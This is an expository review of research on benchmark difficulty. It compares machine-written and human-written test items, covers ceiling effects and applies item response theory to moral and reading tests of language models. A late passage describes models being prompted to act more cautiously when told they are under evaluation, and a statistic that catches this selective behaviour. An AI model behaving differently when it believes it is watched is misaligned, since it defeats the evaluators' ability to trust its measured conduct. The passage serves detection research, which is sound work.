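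A careful judge who accepted the 57%, rejected the 13% and split evenly on the rest would agree with the labels 72% of the time, and all five models appear to have done better. This suggests that the models agreed with some labels that specialists would question, although twelve items are far too few to rely on the exact figure. A model that helped to set the labels could easily do that, and GPT-4, which wrote them, had the highest estimated score. But Claude 3 Haiku, from another company, was level with GPT-3.5, so a connection to the model that wrote the labels doesn't explain the high scores on its own.

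Adversarial role prompts, which told the models to act as, for example, a profit-driven medical assistant, separated them again.

### The same models on triage questions

Kirch's other test is a useful comparison because medical professionals wrote its items. *TRIAGE* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2024) uses 87 short patient descriptions from materials that train doctors to sort casualties. The model assigns each patient to one of four groups, from those with minor injuries to those unlikely to survive, and the training materials supply the label. The researchers found significant differences between models and no ceiling effects. They published the work in *Scientific Reports* as *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark* (2025).

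Sam and Vavekanand give regression estimates for these items too. With the original category descriptions and no ethics prompt, the estimated chance of a correct answer on an average item was 47% for Mistral 7B, 55% for GPT-3.5, 65% for Mixtral, 66% for Claude 3 Haiku, 73% for Claude 3 Opus and 76% for GPT-4. Guessing would give 25%.

GPT-4 leads GPT-3.5 by 22 points on the triage items and by only 3 on MedLaw. In log-odds the two leads are similar, at 0.99 and 0.78, as the logistic curve predicts when the same difference in ability is tested on easier items. The triage test had fewer items (87 against 106) but measured the lead more precisely, and the lead was statistically significant only on that test.

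The human writers can't be credited with all of this, because the triage items have four options and MedLaw's have two, and the subjects are different. Sorting patients also depends on reading symptoms correctly, so some of the spread probably comes from medical knowledge. A model that doesn't know what a slow capillary refill means may put the patient in the wrong group however good its moral judgment is. Kirch and colleagues also found no significant difference between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku on the triage items.

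### Moral Machine cases without a dilemma

High scores also appear on items that no language model wrote. The Moral Machine was a large public survey about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Kazuhiro Takemoto later wrote a program that generates such scenarios in bulk from a template, and Oh and Demberg (2025) of Saarland University adapted it for *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. They mainly studied dilemmas, in which someone dies either way, but they also made cases with an obvious answer to check whether the models could follow the instructions at all. In one, the car either kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red light, or swerves and spares them.

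Oh and Demberg tested four models on 16 versions of this test. Half of the versions called the options "Case 1" and "Case 2", and the other half called them "(A)" and "(B)". Within each half, details such as the order of the options and the punctuation varied. Llama 2 7B averaged 89.5% with the "Case" names and 51.3% with the letters, Mistral 7B 88.4% and 81.5%, Llama 3 8B 94.3% and 90.9%, and Llama 3.1 70B 99.4% and 94.1%.

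Llama 2's score of 51.3% is no better than guessing, but it reflects the model's strong bias toward answering "(B)" much more than its moral judgment. In one version, it chose "(B)" 99.9% of the time, whatever the option said. The option labels also changed the ranking. Llama 2 scored about one point above Mistral when the options were labeled "Case 1" and "Case 2", but 30 points below it when they were labeled with letters.

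Even the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, was less reliable than its averages suggest. It was right in all 16 versions on only 64.5% of the cases. Its lowest score, 79.2%, came when option "(B)" was listed before option "(A)", an unusual order that may never have appeared in its training data. It scored 99.7% on the original "Case" version, so someone who ran only that version would have concluded that nothing was left to measure.

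Oh and Demberg conclude that the larger models understand the task, so their inconsistent answers to the real dilemmas must come from a failure of moral reasoning. The evidence that these models understand the task is good, but the conclusion about moral reasoning is less certain. Neither option in a real dilemma is labelled correct, and a model that rates the two about equally bad could switch between them when the wording changes without having reasoned badly.

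### How far apart the models were

The MedLaw and TRIAGE figures in the table are converted estimates for an average item, without ethics prompts. The Moral Machine figures are scores averaged over eight versions of the prompt.

| Test | Who or what wrote the items | Options | Models | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedLaw | GPT-4 | 2 | 5 | 91% | 95% | 98% |
| TRIAGE | Medical professionals | 4 | 6 | 47% | 65% | 76% |
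| Moral Machine, obvious cases, "Case 1/2" | A program filling in a template | 2 | 4 | 88% | 92% | 99% |
| Moral Machine, obvious cases, "(A)/(B)" | A program filling in a template | 2 | 4 | 51% | 86% | 94% |

Li and colleagues found much the same on their own set of 228 two-option items about conflicts such as a company's profits against its users' privacy. Most of the nine models they tested scored above 90%. When the researchers added persuasive arguments for the less ethical choice, some models' scores held up and others fell sharply, ChatGPT's by more than 20%.

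The tests with high scores all offer two options, one of which is usually the plainly decent thing to do. In MoralChoice, a driver can wait for a pedestrian or run him over, and in the template program, a car can spare three people or kill them. A person could write such items as easily as GPT-4 did, and models would presumably find them just as easy. The scores in the table don't show whether GPT-4's items are easier than human-written ones on the same subject and in the same format, because no two of these tests share both.

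## Experiments comparing machine-written with human-written items

To find out whether machine authorship makes a test easier, researchers have to keep the task the same and change only the author. Gill and colleagues came closest, though they studied reading comprehension, not moral judgment. They had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, write new versions of two human-written tests, then gave both versions to the same five models. Most of the models scored higher on the machine-written questions, but the size of the gap depends on which human-written questions they are compared with.

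### One task, two authors

Both tests ask questions about Wikipedia passages. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negation implies. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use his guitar afterwards. The test also includes three edited copies of each passage. One rewords the negation, one changes what it applies to (so that the guitar burns too), and one removes it. The four passages form a bundle, and a model gets credit for the bundle only if it answers the question correctly for all four.

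DROP questions require arithmetic, counting or sorting with the facts in a passage. Its bundles pair a question with a second version that needs an extra reasoning step. Researchers score DROP by F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the expected one.

GPT-4 Turbo did badly with the original human writers' instructions, so Gill and colleagues wrote new prompts that took it through the task in steps. The model wrote eight questions for each passage, and further calls to it picked the first one that met the criteria. One of the researchers then checked samples of the questions against the original guidelines and judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. Three online workers answered each valid question, and the comparison included only the questions on which at least two workers agreed. That left between 44 and 66 machine-written questions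 or bundles for each measure.

### Scores on the two versions

The table gives each model's score on the human-written version, followed by its score on the machine-written one.

| Model | CondaQA accuracy | CondaQA whole bundles | DROP F1 | DROP whole bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 → 79.7 | 39.5 → 45.5 | 59.3 → 81.8 | 28 → 56 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 → 84.1 | 37.2 → 47.7 | 61.7 → 84.8 | 34 → 60 |
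| o3-mini | 72.4 → 83.1 | 41.9 → 52.3 | 74.3 → 90.9 | 60 → 76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 → 81.4 | 51.2 → 36.4 | 50.5 → 74.6 | 28 → 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.7 → 76.3 | 39.5 → 38.6 | 57.9 → 75.8 | 22 → 44 |
| Gap between best and worst | 11.2 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.9 | 23.8 → 16.3 | 38 → 46 |

On average, the models gained about 7 points on CondaQA accuracy and 21 on DROP F1. The gap between the best and worst model shrank by nearly a third on both measures, as expected from the logistic curve when questions get easier. The gap did not shrink on whole bundles, where most scores lie between 20% and 60%. The curve is steep in that range, so easier questions need not bring the models' scores closer together.

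Llama 3.3 was the main exception. It gained almost nothing on CondaQA accuracy and lost 15 points on whole bundles, where it fell from first place to last. GPT-4o rose from last of the five to first on accuracy. Gill and colleagues conclude that machine-written tests cannot yet replace human-written ones, even for ranking models. Their DROP results are more encouraging, because the five models rank in the same order by F1 on both versions.

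The samples are too small to show much about how the models rank on CondaQA. With 59 questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of about five points, and GPT-4o's lead over o3-mini amounts to less than one question. GPT-4o's 84.1% also doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 59, since 49 would give 83.1% and 50 would give 84.7%. It does match 37 out of 44, and 44 is the number of whole bundles. If GPT-4o's figure comes from that smaller set, it may rank first only because of which questions were counted.

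### Were the human-written questions unusually hard?

Most of the DROP gain probably comes from the choice of human-written questions. Gill and colleagues needed questions that already had a human-written harder version, and these turned out to be difficult. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them, but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the full DROP test set. It scored 84.8 on the machine-written questions, so they were hardly easier for it than ordinary DROP questions.

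The researchers considered whether numerical answers, which get no partial credit, explained the difference. These made up 77% of the answers in the hard sample and 61.6% in the full set, but 96.6% among the machine-written questions, so they can't explain the difference alone. DROP's original writers also had to produce questions that BiDAF, an early reading-comprehension program, could not answer, whereas Gill and colleagues did not require this of GPT-4 Turbo. Part of the apparent effect of human authorship may therefore come from testing the questions on a machine first.

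CondaQA is better evidence, because its sample was typical. For example, o3-mini scored 72.4% both on the sample and on the full development set.

Even there, the researchers removed invalid and ambiguous questions from the machine-written set but did not check the human-written set in the same way. They also asked 16 language-processing researchers and doctoral students to compare questions and edits without telling them which were machine-written. These judges considered 64.5% of the machine-written CondaQA questions valid, against 58.1% of the human-written ones. Some of the models' mistakes on the human-written set may therefore be due to flawed questions. Flawed questions can't explain all of the mistakes, though, since people got 91.9% of CondaQA right in the original study.

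The judges often preferred the machine-written questions. On CondaQA, they chose the machine-written question 35.5% of the time and the human-written one 32.3%, and the rest were ties. Among questions that both the judge and the researcher considered valid, the figures were 53.3% for machine-written and 20.0% for human-written. The judges preferred the human-written versions only for DROP's questions with an added step. A developer relying on these reviews would have picked the machine-written questions without noticing that they were easier.

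### Filtering out the hard cases

Checks for validity can make a test easier. Tang and Qu (2026) measured this on grammar tests in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. Each item is a pair of sentences, one acceptable and one not, and a model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Tang and Qu used human-written and template-made pairs for which every individual human judgment is public. They had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rate each sentence from 1 to 5, and flagged any pair in which the acceptable sentence did not get the higher rating.

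Gemini flagged many pairs whose labels most people had judged correct. Ten smaller open models scored 18.9 points lower on those pairs than on the ones Gemini accepted. Removing every flagged pair raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference. The researchers fixed their method in advance and repeated the test in Dutch, where the models scored 13.4 points lower on the flagged pairs. The models' ranking barely changed, so the filter mainly made them look closer to mastery than they were.

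Human reviewers have the same effect, but milder. Pairs that a single human judge rejected were 13.7 points harder for the models, even when the other judges supported the label. Moral tests go through such filters too. MoralChoice's annotators voted out ambiguous scenarios, and *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* gave priority to the vignettes that scored highest for the intended moral concern, "to favour the clearest exemplars".

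The grammar result can't provide a figure for moral items, but it shows that a filter can raise scores without anyone writing an easier item, and that the filter's effect is separate from the effect of who wrote the items.

### Simpler questions

GPT-4 Turbo's CondaQA questions averaged 18 words, compared with 27 for the human-written ones. About a quarter of them were longer than 20 words, compared with two-thirds of the human-written ones. Gill and colleagues think that human writers interpreted the guidelines more freely and added flourishes, which made their questions less tidy and harder. They also suspect that their own prompts played a part, because splitting the task into steps made the questions more valid but may have made them easier for models to break down. Both explanations are reasonable, but the researchers did not check whether models got the longer questions wrong more often.

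In a smaller German experiment, Säuberli and Clematide (2024, *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*) compared human-written multiple-choice questions about simplified news articles with questions that GPT-4 and Llama 2 wrote about the same articles. Six people first guessed the answers without seeing the article, then answered again with it. The human-written questions were the hardest to guess. GPT-4's were the easiest to answer with the article, and many could be answered from general knowledge of the events. The human writers more often asked what the text itself said, which readers can't guess without the article.

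The six reviewers still gave GPT-4's questions the most "perfect" ratings. Their ratings depended on how answerable a question was and little on how guessable it was. As in Gill's study, the reviewers valued clarity, and clear questions tend to be easy.

Researchers could easily run a similar test on moral items by showing a model the two options without the scenario. A model wouldn't need the scenario to reject running over a pedestrian, for example.

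### Do models do better on their own items?

GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the items in Gill's experiment, gained 3.0 points on CondaQA accuracy, less than any model except Llama. It should have gained the most if models had a special advantage on items they wrote. The three OpenAI models gained an average of 9.3 points, against 3.0 for Llama and Qwen, which might suggest an advantage for models from the same family as the writer, but the two groups gained almost exactly the same amount on DROP.

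*Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024) tested whether models do better on data they wrote themselves. Six models each wrote new data for six existing datasets, which covered tasks such as sorting customer requests and finding names in text. All six then attempted all of the new data. Each model's "bias factor" is how far it beat the six-model average on its own data, minus how far it beat the average on the other models' data. A positive value means the model did relatively better on its own data.

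The researchers report that smaller models favour their own data and larger ones do so very little, but their figures support this only weakly. Mixtral 8x7B had the largest bias factor, about 6 points on a 100-point scale, but most of it came from one dataset of tweets. In the GPT family, the larger model had the higher bias factor. For Llama 3 70B, the paper gives an average of −0.095, but that is the sum of its six values, and the average is −0.016. The larger Llama model therefore did slightly better on its own data than the smaller one, relative to the others. The six averages range from about −4 to +6 points.

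Narrow self-preference therefore doesn't explain much, though a broader resemblance between models might. In Tang and Qu's experiment, the filters came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the ten models under test came from seven developers. The pairs that a filter wrongly flagged were harder in all 70 combinations of filter and model. Models from different companies seem to find many of the same items hard, so using another company's model to write or check the items may not remove the problem.

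Maheshwari and colleagues also found that machine-written data preserved the models' ranking better than they preserved the models' scores. They recommend having several models write the items and averaging the results. Their measure squares the difference between scores on real and machine-written data, so it doesn't show whether the machine-written data were easier or harder.

### Misjudging difficulty

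Asking a model for harder items works only if the model can judge difficulty. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked several models to sort questions from a college admission test into easy, medium and hard, and compared the results with the test's own difficulty levels. GPT-5.4 labelled 92% of the medium questions and 57% of the hard ones as easy, and it recognised fewer than 5% of the hard ones. GPT-4.1, an older model, recognised 43%. The researchers suggest that stronger models have a "curse of knowledge", meaning they can't tell which questions students would find hard because the models have no trouble with those questions. Telling GPT-4.1 to respond as a weak student made it much better at spotting hard questions, though this didn't work for every model.

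Wang and colleagues warn that a model which can't recognise difficulty may be unable to write items at a chosen level. That seems likely, but the experiment only covers difficulty for students. Someone building a test for language models wants to know what other models will get wrong, and GPT-5.4 may be right that most of these questions are easy for language models. When asked for questions that are hard for students, it could write ones that are too hard, since it considers ordinary hard questions easy.

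Models may contain more information about difficulty than their answers show. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 60 models to predict how difficult people had rated competition mathematics problems. The predictions correlated with the human ratings at about 0.88. Estimates based on the models' performance were less useful and became misleading as a model improved during training. If the same is true of moral items, developers would do better to calibrate difficulty against human ratings than against earlier models.

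MoralChoice asked GPT-4 to write easy items for its low-ambiguity half, so misjudged difficulty can't explain the scores there. Misjudged difficulty matters more for developers who now ask models to write harder moral items.

### Making machine-written items hard

This doesn't mean that machine-written tests have to be easy. *Static Benchmarks Are Broken* (2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argues for tests that a computer generates anew for each evaluation, so models cannot have memorised the items. Scores on fixed tests such as MMLU drop sharply when someone reorders the answers, rewords the question or adds irrelevant details, which suggests that models have partly memorised those tests.

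New items remove one source of inflated scores, but they can still be easy. GPT-4 Turbo wrote new CondaQA questions, and Gill and colleagues found no paraphrases of the human-written questions among 50 that they checked. The models still did better on GPT-4 Turbo's questions than on the human-written ones. New tests work best in subjects like arithmetic, where a program can make a problem harder by adding steps and then calculate the new answer. This method doesn't work for moral scenarios, because no program can calculate the right answer.

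Developers can instead control the structure of a moral scenario. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues began with a template that specifies an action, a good result and a harm. It varies three things: whether the harm is a means to the good result or a side effect, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether the person acts or fails to prevent someone else from acting. GPT-4 filled in the details and a program assembled the pieces, producing eight versions of each of the 50 scenarios. In one scenario, an architect named Noor can renovate a park, which means closing a place that residents love. In another version of it, the park would close anyway because of a city order.

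GPT-4 therefore didn't have to solve the dilemmas to write them. It still often confused the means and side-effect versions when it wrote them together, so the researchers generated the two separately.

People and two models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, rated 80 of the 400 items. The models' ratings correlated with people's at between 0.44 and 0.58, well short of a ceiling. Both people and models were less willing to permit avoidable harms and harms used as a means. The effects on people were small, at 0.24 and 0.09 points on a five-point scale, and the difference between acting and failing to act was not as predicted. Fränken and colleagues think the generated stories left too much unspecified. A reader might assume, for instance, that somebody else would renovate the park if Noor didn't.

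These items avoid the ceiling partly because they have no labels. The researchers compare ratings across versions of a story to see whether a model responds to a morally relevant change, rather than computing an agreement score. *Consistency Is Not Validity* describes a different safeguard, for dilemmas that a model extracted from classic novels. A logic program checked that each of the two duties could be fulfilled but not both, and rejected 29 of 185 candidates. This rules out dilemmas with an easy compromise, provided the model translated the story into logic correctly.

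Gill and colleagues doubt that developers can make items difficult by revising prompts alone. Each round of revision would need new questions, a validity check, at least three human answers per question and new model scores. Choosing items because current models fail them also tends to produce artificial ones.

### The missing comparison on moral items

No published study appears to have given the same models human-written and machine-written versions of one moral test. The nearest comparison used human ratings. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) had a language model add to an established set of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing. People's ratings of the old and new sentences differed by 0.14 points on average, within the 0.30 margin that the researchers treated as negligible.

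Items with similar ratings can still differ in difficulty. In one item from the original set, a man cancels a blind date as soon as he sees the woman, and the reader has to work out why that is cruel. The machine-written sentences printed beside it all describe open mockery or insults, such as a man loudly calling a passerby pathetic. Five examples are weak evidence, and the researchers had prompted the model for mocking, belittling or exclusion without physical harm, but the contrast resembles the one between GPT-4's reading questions and the human-written ones.

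*Consistency Is Not Validity* also compares the dilemmas from novels with dilemmas that a model invented, but it uses them to train another model, not as test items. A model wrote the final text in both cases.

The filtering effect is the reading-comprehension finding most likely to apply to moral tests, and it may well be stronger there. A reading question can be hard and still have an answer that everyone accepts after checking the passage. Moral cases are often hard because people weigh the considerations differently, so keeping only items with agreed answers removes much of the difficulty. This may be why GPT-5 scored almost perfectly even on the human-written Moral Stories. For labelled moral items with two options, requiring an agreed answer may affect difficulty more than who wrote the scenario does.

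The 7-point gain on CondaQA can't serve as an estimate for moral tests, because strong models score so close to the maximum on plain moral items that any effect of authorship would appear as a difference of only a point or two. Detecting a drop from 99% to 97% with 80% power would take about 760 items from each kind of author, more than ten times as many as Gill and colleagues had. A useful study would give people and a model the same moral rules and format, have the same annotators review both sets of items, and also test models on the items the annotators rejected.

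## Item difficulty analysed across many models

Researchers can find out whether a set of moral items is too easy by giving the same items to dozens of models, without needing a matched human-written test. The pattern of right and wrong answers shows how difficult each item is and how well it separates the strongest models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected answers from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped the low-ambiguity half of MoralChoice because the models' scores were too close together.

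### How much one item contributes

The one-parameter curve treats every item as equally good at telling strong models from weak ones. Real items vary, so researchers usually add a second number for each item, its discrimination:

chance correct = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

A discrimination of 1 gives the same curve as before. With a discrimination of 2, a model one unit above an item's difficulty answers correctly 88% of the time instead of 73%, and a model one unit below it 12% instead of 27%. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted this curve to the answers of up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and avoid falsehoods. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark.

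An item's information is a²p(1 − p), where a is its discrimination and p is the model's chance of answering correctly. The standard error of a model's estimated ability is one over the square root of the total information from all the items. With a discrimination of 1, an item that the model gets right half the time carries 0.25, while one that it gets right 99.3% of the time carries 0.0067. It therefore takes about 376 of the easier items to measure the model's ability as precisely as ten of the harder ones.

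The table gives the information that different items carry about a model of ability 3.

| Item difficulty | Discrimination 0.5 | Discrimination 1 | Discrimination 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.049 | 0.11 | 0.071 |
| −2 | 0.018 | 0.0067 | 0.0002 |

High discrimination helps only near an item's difficulty. For a model far above the difficulty of the table's easiest items, the least discriminating of those items provides nearly a hundred times as much information as the most discriminating, because the model is almost certain to get the latter right. A developer who chose easy items for how well they separate weak models from middling ones would make the test even worse at comparing the best models.

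Guessing lowers item information further. With two answer options, an item matched to the model's ability provides 0.083 instead of 0.25, and the easy item provides 0.0033 instead of 0.0067.

### Estimating difficulty when nearly every answer is right

Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance, so a program has to estimate both from the answers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) describes one method, which starts from rough values, holds the items fixed and finds the abilities that best fit the observed answers. It then holds the abilities fixed, does the same for the items, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers have to choose them, for example by setting the average ability to 0 and its spread to 1. Difficulty values from different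 studies are therefore not directly comparable.

This procedure cannot estimate the difficulty of an item at ceiling. If 53 models all answer an item correctly, a difficulty of −5 fits the data well, −10 fits better and −20 better still, so there is no best estimate. There is also no best estimate of ability for a model with a perfect score, because a higher ability always fits better.

This would happen very often on easy moral items. If 53 unrelated models each have a 99% chance of getting an item right, they all get it right about 59% of the time. Exactly one model misses it another 31% of the time, and the estimates then depend heavily on which one. If the weakest model misses it, the item separates weaker from stronger models perfectly, and its estimated discrimination rises without limit. If one of the strongest misses it, the answers show no sign that ability helps, and the estimated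 discrimination falls towards zero.

Near-zero discrimination makes the difficulty value unstable, because the program divides by discrimination to calculate it. An item that 52 of 53 models get right has log-odds of about 3.95 for an average model. Its difficulty is −3.95 if its discrimination is 1, −39.5 if it is 0.1, and −79 if it is 0.05. Takayama and Shimizu warn that one such item can dominate the average difficulty of a whole test. When they fitted their model to MMLU records from 6,544 model entries, 121 of the 270 high school mathematics items had a discrimination of zero. Those items were too hard for most of the models, but items that are too easy cause the same problem.

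Researchers deal with this in a few ways. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which all the models did equally well or badly, and Land and Bikel allowed no difficulty below −2 or above 2. Researchers can also use a prior, a starting assumption that pulls extreme estimates back towards ordinary values. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested theirs by splitting the models into two halves and fitting the curve to each half separately. The 25 most discriminating items on one safety benchmark kept 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half without the prior, and 68% with it.

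These fixes give every item and model a finite estimate, but they can't add information that is missing from the answers. If two models get every item right, a prior gives them the same ability estimate, and its value depends mostly on the prior the researchers chose.

### MoralChoice among 56 benchmarks

Desai and colleagues chose 53 models from 31 model families. The open models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. Seventeen of the benchmarks measured capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 measured safety, broadly defined to include bias, privacy and ethics. The researchers used at most 1,000 items from each benchmark.

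Before comparing the benchmarks, the researchers checked each one for saturation. They divided the gap between the best and median models' scores by the range of possible scores, and called a benchmark saturated if the result was below 0.05. Four whole benchmarks were saturated, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and IMDB, which asks whether a film review is positive. The researchers also dropped saturated parts of otherwise usable benchmarks, including the low-ambiguity half of MoralChoice, where the best model beat the median by less than 5% of the possible range.

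The median model was not especially strong, since developers had released 27 of the 53 models before October 2024 and many of the rest were small. It still scored within five points of the best model on GPT-4's easy moral items. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the set date from August and September 2025, so stronger models have come out since, but they have no more room to score higher on these items than the tested models had.

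The 0.05 rule is a rough screen. On 687 items, scores of 97% and 93% differ by more than three standard errors, yet the test would count as saturated under the rule. A test could also pass because the best model beats the median by ten points, even if the top five models are tied. The rule doesn't depend on how close scores are to the maximum, so a test on which every model scored about 50% would also fail. For MoralChoice, a ceiling is the obvious explanation, given the scores that Scherrer and colleagues published in 2023.

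Removing the low-ambiguity half of MoralChoice left two ethics benchmarks. One was a harder version of the human-written ETHICS dataset, and the other was MoralChoice's high-ambiguity half, which has no right answers. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on the ethics benchmarks were closer to the rankings on capability benchmarks than to each other.

They also looked at individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the answers and fitted the one-parameter curve to the rest in two ways, once with a single ability per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. They then compared how well the two versions predicted the hidden answers using AUC, the chance that a curve gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction.

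Using a separate ability for each benchmark in a pair raised AUC by only 0.012 on average when one benchmark tested ethics and the other capability, the same gain as for two capability benchmarks. The gain was 0.062 when one benchmark rewarded refusing harmful requests and the other rewarded answering harmless ones. Models that do well on one of these tend to do badly on the other.

These moral tests may partly measure general capability, but there are other reasons why separate abilities bring only a small gain. Both versions of the curve include the difficulty of each item, and difficulty alone predicts many answers, so separate abilities can improve the predictions only so much. The high-ambiguity items are a bigger problem. A score of 1 on such an item can't mean that the model was right, so any "ability" estimated from these items is a tendency to lean towards certain actions.

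The answer format probably matters too. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same scoring format ranked models similarly, and that a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. For MoralChoice, they told each model which few words it could use and forbade it to begin with "As an AI language model". The ethics benchmarks and most of the capability benchmarks reward models that follow instructions like these. The researchers say that their analysis does not separate out general ability, which may raise scores on almost any test.

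### Easy items in general benchmarks

Other audits have looked for easy items in benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, including MMLU. Few items had a difficulty above 1.0, while the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0. With a discrimination of 1, a model with an ability of 3.0 answers an item of difficulty 1 correctly 88% of the time, and a model at 3.5 does so 92% of the time. Half a unit of ability would therefore add about four percentage points on items of difficulty 1, and less on the easier items that make up most of the benchmarks.

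Zhou and colleagues tested only 12 models and deliberately included four weak ones, because strong models alone would have solved most items and made those items look equally easy. That was sensible, but it affects the ability scale. An ability of 3.0 means that a model is far above the average of this group, and that average depends on how many weak models the group includes.

Sun and colleagues, who fitted the one-parameter curve to 25 benchmarks, also measured how evenly each benchmark's items cover the range of difficulty. In 10 of the 25, the items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the range to be evenly spread. ScienceQA was the most uneven, even though it has 4,241 items. They first rescaled the difficulties to run from 0 to 1. If they set 0 at each benchmark's easiest item and 1 at its hardest, a set of uniformly easy moral items could still look well spread.

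Land and Bikel used their table of answers to look for wrong labels. Their version of the curve has an upper limit, which is the chance that an extremely strong model matches the label. They fitted each item once with this limit at 100% and once with it at 0. If the answers fit the second version better, stronger models were less likely to match the label, which makes the label suspect. GPT-5.4 classified 95% of the 200 most suspect items as mislabelled, based on assessments from several strong models.

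Like Vendrow and colleagues' recheck of older tests, this method misses any bad label that all the strong models agree with. GPT-5.4 would probably accept such a label too.

### Choosing items to suit the model

If most items provide little information about a strong model, an obvious solution is to give it only the ones that do. Some school and university exams already do this by computer. The program estimates the test-taker's ability, asks the item that is most informative at that level, updates the estimate and chooses again. In 2025, Hofmann and colleagues applied this approach to tests of language models' capabilities, with a method called Fluid Benchmarking.

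Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the items' properties from three-quarters of their models and tested the method on the rest. On several safety benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough to reproduce the full score, which cut costs by 97–99%. But because the method aims to reproduce the full score, even a short version that works perfectly will give a saturated score if the full test is saturated.

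Adaptive selection can't help if the bank has no items near the best models' ability. Suppose all 687 items have a difficulty of −2 and the model's ability is 3. Each item then provides 0.0067 units of information, so it doesn't matter which ones the program picks. Asking all of them gives a total of 4.6 and a standard error of 0.47 on the ability scale. Twenty items of difficulty 3 would provide 5.0 units, slightly more than the whole bank.

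Asking the same questions many times doesn't solve this either. Suppose a model improves only on items within a certain range of difficulty, and the benchmark has a gap in difficulty at least that wide. Sun and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no number of repeated runs can detect the improvement better than chance. Their theorem doesn't assume the logistic curve, under which a more able model does slightly better on every item. Under that assumption, an improvement above the hardest item does raise the score, but by so little that it takes thousands of items to detect.

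The remaining option is to add items. Sun and colleagues built BenchFill, a tool that finds the largest gap in a benchmark and has a language model rewrite nearby items to fit it. The tool gives the new items to models whose abilities are already known and calculates difficulty from their answers, not from the rewriter's opinion. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks shrank the three largest gaps by about a third on average, close to the best possible result.

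This method would have two problems with moral items. If all the models with known abilities get a new item right, the item's difficulty has no finite value, so the tool can show only that the item is still too easy. GPT-5.4 and human experts were able to check BenchFill's answers because the benchmarks covered subjects such as mathematics, but experts may not agree on the answer to a moral item hard enough to fill a gap.

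A strong model should rarely fail easy items, so several failures suggest that it is behaving unusually. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models in a system prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, sometimes only on certain kinds of request. A statistic that measures how improbable a model's pattern of answers is, given its ability, caught at least 80% of the cases where the caution was selective, but wrongly flagged 10% of normal models. A developer could keep easy moral items for this purpose, even if they no longer help rank models.

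### Objections to using the method on models

Psychologists designed item response theory for exams with thousands of candidates, but benchmarks have many items and few models. Takayama and Shimizu found in simulations that the error in the items' estimated properties falls with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Asking the same model again reduces noise in its answers but doesn't add a new test-taker. Zhou and colleagues estimated four properties of each item from 12 answers.

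Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 combinations of benchmarks, models and methods, based on six real benchmarks. The classical methods sometimes became impractical on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few models or when the models' abilities weren't normally distributed. One of the four methods simulated was a neural network of the same type as the one Zhou and colleagues used. Zhou and colleagues checked that their results were stable when they changed which items they used, but the small number of models is the greater worry. Sun and colleagues, who also used 12 models for most of their benchmarks, left out one model at a time and found their difficulty estimates stable. This shows that no single model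 had too much influence, but a different set of 12 could still give different results.

Models are also not independent, because many are versions of the same base model and developers often train on similar text. Takayama and Shimizu found that models derived from Mistral formed a visibly separate band on one MMLU subject, with average scores that differed from those of other models with the same estimated ability. Fifty-three models from 31 families therefore provide less evidence than 53 unrelated ones. To account for this, Land and Bikel excluded models whose right and wrong answers were too similar to another model's. Desai and colleagues resampled whole families when they calculated the uncertainty of their rank correlations.

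The most serious objection for moral tests is that one number may not describe a model's ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained 47% of the differences between models on their eight safety benchmarks, and three explained 77%. Strictness in refusing requests was almost unrelated to truthfulness (correlation 0.01).

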